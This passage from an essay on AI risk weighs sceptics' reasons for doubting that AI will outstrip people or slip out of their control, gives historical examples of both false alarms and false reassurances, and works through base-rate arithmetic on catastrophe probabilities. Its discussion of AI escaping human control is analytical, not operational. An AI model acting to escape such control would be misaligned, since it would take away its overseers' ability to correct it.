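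A confident sceptic also needs a reason why AI will not become more capable than people, or why people will keep control of it if it does. HumanProgress offered two reasons in 2023. The first was that computers mastered chess by playing a simple, bounded game millions of times, which nobody can do with the real world. The second was that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. AI agents have since become much better at long, open-ended work on computers, which weakens the first reason. The second remains possible, but nobody knows where the returns would start to diminish.

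The sceptics' predictions have a mixed record. They were right that the famines predicted for the 1970s would not happen and, so far, that civilisation would survive its weapons. In the persuasion tournament, however, the more sceptical group underestimated AI progress by more than the worried group did. Few of those who dismiss the risk have said what they expect AI to be unable to do by a given date, so an outsider could put Brand's question to them as well and ask what AI would have to do before they admitted that their reason for confidence was wrong.

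Many confident reassurances have also proved wrong. Because of Knut Ångström's experiment, meteorologists believed for decades that more carbon dioxide could not warm the planet. Manufacturers insisted that nobody had shown CFCs to be harmful. A list of such cases would be as easy to compile as Mueller's list of alarms and would be equally biased.

Someone who starts from a base rate of 5 percent needs evidence that favours safety by about 53 to 1 to lower the probability of catastrophe to 0.1 percent, or evidence that favours catastrophe by 171 to 1 to raise it to 90 percent. In Mazur's study of health warnings, the most useful sign that a warning was correct was a scientific source, with a ratio of perhaps 3 to 1. Evidence strong enough to justify either conclusion would have to come from AI systems themselves and from how well people manage to control them.
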